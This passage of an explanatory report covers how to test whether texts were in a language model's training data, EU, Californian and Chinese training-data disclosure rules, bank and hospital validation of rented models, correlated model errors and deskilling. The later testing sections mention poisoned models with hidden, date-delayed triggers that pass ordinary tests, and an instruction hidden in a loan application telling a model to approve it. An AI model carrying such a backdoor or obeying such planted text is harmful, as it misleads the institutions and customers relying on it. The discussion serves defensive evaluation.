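Copyright owners often need to list individual works. The film company Strike 3, for example, accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of its films. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that lets the tester set a limit on the expected share of works wrongly listed as training data.

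The tester first calculates a score, such as the loss, for each candidate text and for n texts known to be unseen. Each candidate then gets a p-value, which estimates how often an unseen text would score at least as low:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts with the same score or lower) ÷ (n + 1).

The table shows an invented example with ten candidates, 99 unseen texts and a target of at most 10 per cent false entries. The tester sorts the candidates by p-value and gives each a limit of its rank divided by ten, times 0.10.

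| Rank | Unseen texts scoring as low | p-value | Limit | p-value × 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.246 |
| 8 | 57 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.348 |
| 9 | 76 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.462 |
| 10 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.558 |

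The tester finds the last row where the p-value is no higher than the limit and names every text down to that row, which here gives three texts. If all ten candidates were unseen, on average 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 of them would have a p-value of 0.03 or less, which is a tenth of the three named. With a flat cutoff of 0.10, the tester would have named five texts, but on average one unseen text in ten would fall below that cutoff by chance.

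This calculation is too cautious if some candidates were in the training data, because fewer of them can then cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the share of training texts among the candidates from the p-values near 1, which come almost entirely from unseen texts. If they put the training share at 40 per cent, they multiply every p-value by 0.6, as in the last column. The fourth text's p-value then falls below its limit, so the text joins the list, while the fifth's is still slightly too high.

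Ten texts illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to estimate the training share reliably. The proof for the adjusted method holds only as the number of candidates grows very large. It also limits only the average share of false entries over many lists, so any particular list could contain a larger share.

In one experiment on WikiMIA with a target error rate of 5 per cent, 4.94 per cent of the texts on the method's list were wrongly named as training data, compared with 13.11 per cent for an earlier method. But the method misses most of the training data. With three models and a target of 10 per cent, it found between 0.5 and 5.9 per cent of the training texts, depending on the model and the score. Raising the target to 30 per cent increased this to between 10 and 53 per cent.

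The objection from Zhang and colleagues also applies to this method, which assumes that the known unseen texts resemble any unseen texts among the candidates. WikiMIA meets this condition because all its unseen texts are recent. A newspaper testing its 2015 archive would struggle to find similar articles that the model is known not to have seen, since it published the whole archive. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing with material from after the model's cutoff date, which brings back the problem of dates, or with private documents, which may differ from published articles in other ways. The method is an improvement for anyone testing thousands of texts at once, but only if they have a fair comparison set.

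### Using the order of the training data

Suppose a start-up sells a hospital a medical model that it says it built from scratch, but the makers of an open-weight model suspect it is a fine-tuned copy of their model. Kuditipudi and colleagues can test for this without unseen texts.

Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in its training. The maker takes a sample of its own training texts, measures the probability that the start-up's model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the original training run. An unrelated model should show no correlation with the maker's shuffled order, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

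Because the shuffle is random, the p-value can be calculated exactly, and with enough texts even a faint pattern is convincing. A correlation of 0.02 across 100,000 texts is 0.02 × √100,000 ≈ 6.3 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and the maker can reduce the noise this adds by subtracting an unrelated model's log-probability for each text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was around one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases.

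The test requires the original model's owner to have shuffled the training data, kept a record of the order and be willing to use or share it. The tester also needs the suspect model's probabilities, or enough answers to estimate them. If the tester has only text that the suspect model wrote, the owner can count how many of the text's phrases also occur in early and late parts of the training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens of text. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the owner repeats the last part of its own model's training on reshuffled data and checks which version assigns the text the highest probability.

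With a positive result, the hospital would know which training record applies to most of its model, but not what the start-up added during fine-tuning.

### Tracing an answer back to a document

If a model suggests a surprising dose, a doctor may want to know where it came from. If the training data is open, the doctor can search it for the model's exact words. Infini-gram, the index that Shi and colleagues used to filter their unseen texts, makes this possible for very large collections. It sorts every position in the data by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words, so a program can quickly look up a phrase of any length. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this kind of index to show which parts of an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in its training data.

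A match does not show that the document caused the answer. If the model writes "take one tablet daily with food", the search may return thousands of leaflets, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing. The model may also have assembled the sentence from general patterns. A document can also affect an answer without sharing any of its words. The student models learned a preference for owls from lists of numbers, and a search for "owl" in those lists would find nothing. Matching is still useful to the doctor, who can see whether the same dose appears in a hospital guideline or only in forum posts.

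*Influence estimates* try to measure a document's causal effect on an answer, which is how much less probable the answer would have been if the developer had left the document out of training. Retraining without the document would show this but costs too much, so researchers estimate how training on the document would shift the model's weights and how that shift would change the answer's probability. A document gets a high score if its shift makes the answer more likely.

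Estimating how much each training document influenced an answer requires both the documents and the model's weights. Hohensinner and colleagues likewise say that researchers can investigate where a model's weights hold knowledge from a particular source only if the developer discloses both. The estimate is an approximation that works best for small changes near the end of training, but modern models go through several long stages. Duplicates also make the scores harder to interpret. If forty websites carry the same dosing page, each copy may score low even though the copies together determined the answer. A high score is a good reason to examine a document, or to retrain a small model without it and see what changes.

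### Which claims each method supports

None of these methods can show that a kind of data was absent. To confirm that a model had never trained on outdated dosing advice, a hospital would have to test every such text, including those it doesn't know about, with a test that missed nothing. With a target of 10 per cent false entries in its list of suspected training texts, the method by Liu and colleagues missed at least 94 per cent of the real ones. Even for the texts tested, an empty list would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not trained on them. If the developer published all its training data, a search can rule out an exact sentence, but the same advice may appear in other words.

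| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test on one text | Token probabilities and comparable unseen texts | The text deserves a closer look | Nobody can establish the false-positive rate |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and matching private texts | The developer probably used the collection | The two groups differ for other reasons |
| Planted marker | Token probabilities and a marker placed before collection | The model trained on text with the marker, at a known error rate | Filters remove the marker or the model forgets it |
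| Verbatim extraction | An ordinary interface | The model trained on the passage or a copy of it | Most training text is too hard to extract |
| Provable Training Data Identification | A score for each text and comparable unseen texts | On average, no more than a chosen share of a list is false | It misses most training texts, and poor comparison texts void the guarantee |
| Training-order test | The owner's ordered data, plus probabilities or text from the suspect model | The suspect model derives from the owner's training run | It reveals nothing about data added later |
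| Exact matching | The full training data and an answer | The same words were in the data | The matching document may not be the cause |
| Influence estimate | The weights and the training data | The document probably affected the answer | The approximation is rough, and duplicates share the credit |

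## What developers must disclose, and how buyers check a model without its data

No outside test can reveal all of a model's training data, but a law can require the developer to publish a description of it. The European Union, California and China all have rules on training data, but none of these rules gives a hospital or bank enough information to judge whether the data was sound. The institution therefore also has to test the finished model on its own cases, and financial regulators have begun to set out how to do this.

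### The European public summary

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including language models, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but need not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering. Developers of open-weight models must publish one too.

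| Data | What the developer must publish | What it may keep private |
|---|---|---|
| All text together | One of three size ranges, types of content, languages, latest collection date | The proportions of the mix |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images or something else | The publishers and the works |
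| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, otherwise a general description | All other names |
| Web pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services | Amounts and contents |
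| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market that wrote it, some information about any others | The text itself |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of the filters |

The categories are broad, with the middle size range running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its type. A developer that used the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and a medical collection of 100 billion tokens would have to name FineWeb but not the medical collection, which is less than 1 per cent of the total.

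Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model learned from its web page about dosing a blood thinner. If the developer crawled the web itself and lists the hospital's domain, the hospital knows that some of its text went into the training data, but not which pages or versions. If the page came through Common Crawl, the developer only has to name that archive. For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer questions from copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest.

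The Commission set these limits to protect trade secrets. It requires the least detail about licensed data because the publishers who signed the licences already know what they sold. That makes sense for copyright, one of the form's main purposes, but a hospital is not a party to those contracts and can learn from the form only that the training data includes licensed text.

The field on synthetic data is more useful to a buyer. Traits pass most easily between models with a shared origin, so a technical adviser could use this field to see whether a developer trained a model on the output of a closely related model.

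Under Article 53, companies that build products on someone else's model also receive private documentation on the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it, although most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. A firm that sells a diagnosis tool could therefore learn details about the training data that the hospital buying the tool would have to ask the firm for.

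For models launched since 2 August 2025, the developer must publish the summary by the launch date. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data.

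### How well developers have filled in the form

As of January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found no public summaries of training content on the sites of the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI). They then widened the search and found four summaries from smaller organizations and a similar document in the files of Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

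They graded all five on 242 questions, such as whether the developer had named a contact and whether the description of a dataset was clear. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplied the score by a weight for the question's importance. The table gives the transparency scores of three models as percentages.

| Part of the form | Apertus | SmolLM3-3B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 87 | 69 | 87 |
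| General information | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Public datasets | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Crawled web pages | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| User data | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 | 60 | 9 |
| Processing | 100 | 92 | 52 |

Apertus, the Swiss model family with open training data, did best. SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face, lost marks on synthetic data because its summary omitted one field and put the answer in the next. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the questions about user data. Microsoft may never have meant this document as its legal summary, since it does not refer to the AI Act.

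These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns from it. Bria AI scored 100 per cent for transparency on six of the eight parts for its Bria 3.2 model, partly because it trained the model only on licensed data, about which the form requires little. The published overall scores also differ by a few points from the averages of the parts, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Phi-4 and the rest is far too large to be explained by this discrepancy.

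OpenAI has since begun to comply. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so that summary appears to have been more than seven months late. The approach of enforcement probably did more than the duty itself to get OpenAI to publish.

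A single summary can also cover a long series of models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the types and quantities of data for Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows this as long as the content stays the same. If further training makes the summary out of date, the Commission expects an update every six months, or sooner for a major change. A hospital that noticed different answers after a model update could not use such a summary to find out whether new training data was the cause.

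Outsiders can check the Apertus summary against the published training data. For the Astra summary, they have to trust OpenAI or use the weak statistical tests that are possible with access only to the model's interface.

### Rules on the quality of the data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a description of the data, whatever its quality. Article 10 sets standards for the data itself, but only in high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, sort emergency patients or help judges apply the law. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. The provider must know where the data came from, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps. The provider of a diagnosis tool, for example, would have to check whether the data covered the kinds of patients the tool will be used on.

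The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, so hospitals and banks will have to wait for them to take effect. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 10 will also be hard to apply to language models. A firm that builds a loan-scoring system on another developer's general-purpose model can examine its own fine-tuning data and test cases, but not 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data that the developer keeps secret. The duty is much better suited to a system trained from scratch on hospital scans.

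China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, oblige providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and work to make the data more accurate and diverse. During an inspection, providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so a tool used only inside a hospital may fall outside them.

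A Chinese technical document of 2024, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for these duties. Before collecting from a source, a provider should sample it and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. The provider should also keep a licence, contract or collection record for each source. Staff should then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96 per cent of those items must pass. The definition of harmful content includes political material that the state forbids, so a pass does not measure quality alone.

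A sample of 4,000 will usually reveal a problem that runs through the data but is likely to miss a small one. If a training set held 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the expected number in the sample would be 4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001. Even if a reader found one, the set could still pass, because the limit allows 160 failures. The Chinese authorities can demand details that a European buyer never sees, but they have no duty to share them with a hospital.

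### California's summaries

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that Californians can use, including systems released as far back as 2022. According to the text on FindLaw, developers must provide a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve items. These include the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serves the product's purpose, how much data there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, when developers collected and first used it, and whether they used synthetic data. Unlike the European Union, California provides no form, so developers choose how much detail to give.

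The law applies to more than the large laboratories. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that a business that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public may have to publish its own summary. The law does not cover tools for a hospital's own medical staff, because its definition of the public excludes those staff.

The table compares what OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) disclose on three of the items.

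| Item | OpenAI | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers | Publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets |
| How the data serves the purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world | It helps create models that combine emotional and raw intelligence |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, as part of the proprietary datasets |

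OpenAI and xAI both describe their data sources in categories that would fit almost any developer, so their disclosures would not help a hospital choose between them. OpenAI adds that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. It gives one summary for all its systems, so a customer cannot use the summary to compare two OpenAI models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI dates the start of its collection to around 2018 and that xAI also names only broad groups of sources.

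Some critics think developers are treating the law as a formality. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's disclosure, citing its layout and style. The disclosure's lack of detail is a better complaint, because style is weak evidence of authorship and a chatbot could have written an accurate document.

### The court case against the California law

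xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025 to stop it enforcing the law. It claimed that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. Forcing the company to reveal them would, it argues, take its property unconstitutionally. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow and that it compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

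The outcome of xAI's challenge depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which would call for a more lenient test. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports California's view in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

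In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal applied a standard between the two and refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited earlier rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that as of 28 November the court had not ruled and developers still had to publish. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could continue for years.

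A broad win for xAI could endanger other laws that make AI companies disclose information, including safety information, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A win for California might still give buyers little information. In response to xAI's trade-secret claim, the state's lawyers stress that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal and that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the court agrees, a developer could cite the ruling to defend a vague summary.

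California's AB 2013 does not set a penalty. Enforcement would likely come through the state's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor the summaries and enforce the law.

### What a buyer still does not know

Neither the European form nor the California law requires a developer to say whether medical exam questions were in the training data. Both require collection dates, but a hospital cannot tell from these how old the medical material is, because an article collected in 2025 may have been written in 2005 and give the doses recommended then.

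The hospital would learn little about the patients in the data, because developers need to fill in the European form's field for national or demographic characteristics only where the information is relevant and easy to obtain. The form also covers languages, so a clinic in Finland could at least find out that a model was trained on little Finnish.

Armed forces can expect even less disclosure. California exempts systems made for defence and offered only to the federal government, and the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A defence ministry would have to obtain the information by contract.

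### The Indian approach to missing information

Banks have long had to carry out *model validation*, which means testing a model themselves before and during use. This traditionally includes examining how the model was built and what data it was trained on. A bank cannot do this when it rents a language model through an interface and the developer will not share the data, so the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, has had to decide what banks should do instead.

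The June 2026 draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) required a bank to validate every model it bought, whatever certificate the supplier offered. Before buying, the bank had to examine the suitability and quality of the supplier's data. Its contract had to secure a right to audit and enough technical documentation to validate the model.

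The final guidance of 3 December is more flexible. A bank that cannot see a model's design or training data may use other methods, such as testing outputs against benchmarks set in advance, back-testing, and assessing whether the outputs are stable and robust (Kumari, 2026, *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*). Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* adds that banks may adjust their contracts and checks on suppliers when information is unavailable. In exceptional cases, they may start using a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals.

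Under the final guidance, as quoted by Mint, a bank that relies on a supplier's model "remains accountable for its outcomes". If the supplier discloses too little, the bank must identify the resulting risks and reduce them. The June draft gave the example of limiting the model's use.

The Reserve Bank did not set a deadline or uniform standards for validation. Requiring access to training data would have ruled out most commercial language models. But without uniform standards, each bank can choose its own tests, and a bank eager to use a model may choose easy ones.

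### How the four tests work

Suppose a bank wants a language model to read loan applications and flag those likely to end in default. For a benchmark test, experienced credit officers agree on the right answers for, say, 1,000 applications, and the bank compares the model's answers with theirs. The bank should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a mark just below the model's score.

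In *back-testing*, the bank gives the model old applications and compares its flags with what the borrowers later did. If a company failed in 2023 and newspapers covered it, a model with 2024 news in its training data may flag the company because of that coverage. The test would then overstate how well the model predicts defaults, and the model would do worse on next year's borrowers, whose outcomes are not in its training data.

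Back-testing therefore needs some information about the training data. The bank can remove names, though other details may identify a well-known company. Loans whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended are safer to use. The European form gives the latest date of data collection, but a developer may go on training the model after that, so the bank would have to allow some margin. Loans to small private borrowers whom no newspaper mentioned are also suitable.

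The stability test repeats the same application many times, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If the model flags an applicant in 17 runs out of 20, whether that person gets a loan could depend on which run the bank uses. The average score over 1,000 files can look good even when individual results vary like this. The bank should also repeat the test with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the applicant's debts in a different order. It should run the full set again whenever the supplier changes the model.

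To test robustness, the bank gives the model inputs that are likely to cause errors, such as poor scans, missing pages, two different incomes on one form, or a sentence hidden in the application that tells the model to approve it. A model that handles all the ordinary files correctly could still wrongly approve an application because of one hidden sentence. The June draft called for tests with abnormal inputs, manipulation and adversarial conditions.

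Hospitals can use the same methods. For instance, they could run the model on old cases in which surgery later confirmed the diagnosis, and compare its drafts with what the surgeons found. Unpublished records are best because the model is unlikely to have seen them. But a hospital that has already sent the records through an interface should check whether the provider kept them for training.

### American rules for hospitals and banks

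The American health department tried to give hospitals more information about the training data. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required makers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include which patients the developer included in the training data and which it left out, how representative the included patients are, and how the tool performed in tests. This information would answer several questions that the European summary leaves open.

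The rule has always had limited reach over language models, because it binds the maker of the record software, which may know little more than the hospital does about a model it rents from a laboratory. Duke wrote Scout itself, so no software maker had to give it such information about the OpenAI models that Scout uses. In December 2025 the department proposed deleting the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital choosing a tool would therefore be unwise to rely on the rule, and should ask for the same information in its contract.

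American bank regulators dealt with secret models well before language models. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they advised banks to ask a supplier for evidence of how it had developed and tested its model. If the supplier withheld details, the bank was to rely more on benchmarks and on varying the inputs to see how the outputs changed. The Reserve Bank of India's alternative methods closely resemble this advice.

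In April 2026 the American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that excludes generative AI. American banks must still manage the risks of language models under their general duty to operate safely, but they have less specific direction than banks in India.

### Which faults the tests find

Output tests are good at finding common errors, whatever the cause. If a model gives an outdated dose in one case out of 100, a hospital that tries 1,000 randomly chosen cases will almost certainly see the error. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 1,000 tests.

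| Share of cases with the fault | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 per cent |

These figures assume that the hospital's test cases resemble its real work and that someone recognises the error. If the answer key comes from the superseded guideline, the model's wrong dose will match the key and count as correct. A record of sources could expose that mistake.

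A fault that affects only one group of patients is harder to find than the table suggests. If 2 per cent of the hospital's patients belong to a group that was rare in the training data, 1,000 random cases will include about 20 of them. An error rate of 5 per cent would produce about one error in those 20 cases, and a rate of 10 per cent about two, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart. The hospital would have to deliberately collect several hundred cases from that group, and without the training data it has to guess which groups to test.

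Output testing fails most clearly with backdoors, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models passed ordinary tests. Adding more ordinary test cases helps little, because the attacker picks the trigger and the tester cannot know what it is. An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only after a certain date, so the model would pass every test until then.

Subtler false beliefs fall in between. The NYU Langone experiment showed that a benchmark of general language skill is the wrong test for them, but a check of individual medical claims caught most of the harmful passages in that experiment.

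Testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for inspecting the data when errors are frequent, easy to recognise and similar from month to month. A bank could use it to approve a model that sorts customer emails, since a badly sorted email wastes only a few minutes. Testing would be a poor basis for letting the same model send payments, because one hidden instruction or rare trigger could move money, and 1,000 clean results would be only weak evidence that this won't happen.

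## How dependence on language models causes harm in critical sectors

A model that passes an institution's tests can still do harm once people depend on it. Institutions that use similar models may all make the same mistake. Staff may lose the ability to do the work themselves, and the supplier may stop providing the service. The seriousness of the harm would depend on how widely critical sectors use language models and what they use them for.

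### How far critical sectors use language models

Most adoption figures count any use of a language model, whether for drafting an email or deciding a loan. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 British family doctors, Blease and colleagues found that 20 per cent used ChatGPT or similar tools at work. Of those users, 29 per cent used the tools to write up appointments, and 28 per cent, or about one in eighteen of all the doctors surveyed, asked them to suggest diagnoses.

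The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75 per cent of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI. Foundation models, the general-purpose class that includes language models, accounted for 17 per cent of the uses. Of all AI uses, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Older systems such as fraud detectors probably make many of these automated decisions.

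The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. That total includes projects still in development. Two years later, the number is almost certainly higher.

Armed forces have gone beyond trials of language models. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into the department's work. The American military has since confirmed that it used AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced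 AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

There is less information about power, water and transport. GovConWire reports that some organizations that operate and defend American critical infrastructure have access to Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. This is evidence that language models are used to protect networks, but it does not show that they are used to run facilities such as power stations.

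Language models in critical sectors seem mostly to draft, search and advise, as Scout does at Duke, while a person formally makes the decision. Having a person decide limits the harm only if that person notices when the model is wrong.

### Why similar models make the same mistakes

If two hospitals use the same model, its errors reach both. Choosing different models helps less than one might expect, because developers train on the same web archives, generate synthetic text with a few popular models and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. One set of poisoned web pages could also end up in several developers' training data.

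Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap, using two public leaderboards and a task of matching CVs to jobs. For the leaderboards' multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that two good models would not look similar merely because both are usually right. On one leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

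Models had more errors in common if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design, and more accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different developers. A bank that buys the two best models on the market may therefore have more overlap in their errors than one that pairs a strong model with a mediocre one, though the mediocre model would make more mistakes.

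Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although one may be closer to the truth than the others, making better models more likely to choose it. This could explain some of the overlap in models' errors. But when two models suggest the same wrong drug, the danger to the patient is the same whatever the reason.

Shared errors also affect the testing of models, because institutions often use one language model to grade another's answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives a sense of the loss:

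10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as three or four independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues made, a tester would have found one system significantly better than another only by ignoring the judges' shared errors.

Changing the type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds of judge improved the results only slightly. The paper suggests several causes, including shared training, an overly literal reading of the marking rules and disagreement among the human graders who supplied the reference answers. Its data could not show which of these were responsible. If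 the graders' disagreement was a cause, some of the judgments counted as errors may have been correct.

### What a second model is worth

Suppose a bank uses two models to decide whether loan applications meet its rules, and each is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent of cases. If the errors have a correlation of r, the share becomes

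0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95.

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.0025 + 0.02375 = 0.02625, or about 2.6 per cent, more than ten times as high.

Now suppose staff review every application on which the models disagree. Because each answer is yes or no, when both models are wrong they agree, and nobody reviews the application. The table shows what happens to the first model's 1,000 errors in 20,000 applications.

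| Correlation between the models' errors | Errors the second model exposes | Errors nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.21 | About 750 | About 250 |
| 0.5 | 475 | 525 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second model still exposes nearly half of the errors, so it may well be worth its price. But if the bank assumes that the two models' errors are independent, it will expect 50 unnoticed errors instead of 525, and might remove a human check that it still needs.

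The bank can measure the correlation by testing the models on 1,000 applications with known answers. It should see two or three joint errors if the models err independently and about 26 if the correlation is 0.5, so the test can easily distinguish the two cases. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on agreement between models.

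The same arithmetic applies to customers when different banks use the two models. If one bank's model rejects a creditworthy applicant, an independent model at a second bank would also reject them 5 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, that figure would be 52.5 per cent. An error that one bank could regard as minor may then prevent a person from getting credit at all.

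Researchers have found that language models make correlated errors on exam questions, grading tasks and CVs. We can infer fairly safely from those tests that many hospitals or banks would fail together if they used the same model. It is uncertain how far this holds when they use different models on real patients or loans.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a tool may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an image-recognition tool that highlights possible growths on the live video of a patient's bowel, and the doctors then did some examinations with the tool and some without.

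The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

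The study was observational, however, so other things may have changed along with the tool. The doctors carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without the tool, compared with 795 before, so they may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it three months earlier. Since such tools generally raise detection in trials, this suggests that something besides lost skill lowered the rates.

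The tool was also not a language model. Spotting a growth on video is a perceptual skill, which may fade differently from the ability to work through a diagnosis or read a contract. A similar decline among doctors who use language models is plausible, but the Polish study cannot establish it.

More direct evidence comes from programmers, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The developers with the assistant had finished the task only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended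 to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But the developers took the quiz soon after a single short task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. If it does, the risk is greatest for trainees. An experienced credit officer who uses a model for a year can probably recover much of what she forgets, but a new recruit who has always used one may never have learned the skills. A bank would not notice they were missing until it needed someone to check the model or work without it.

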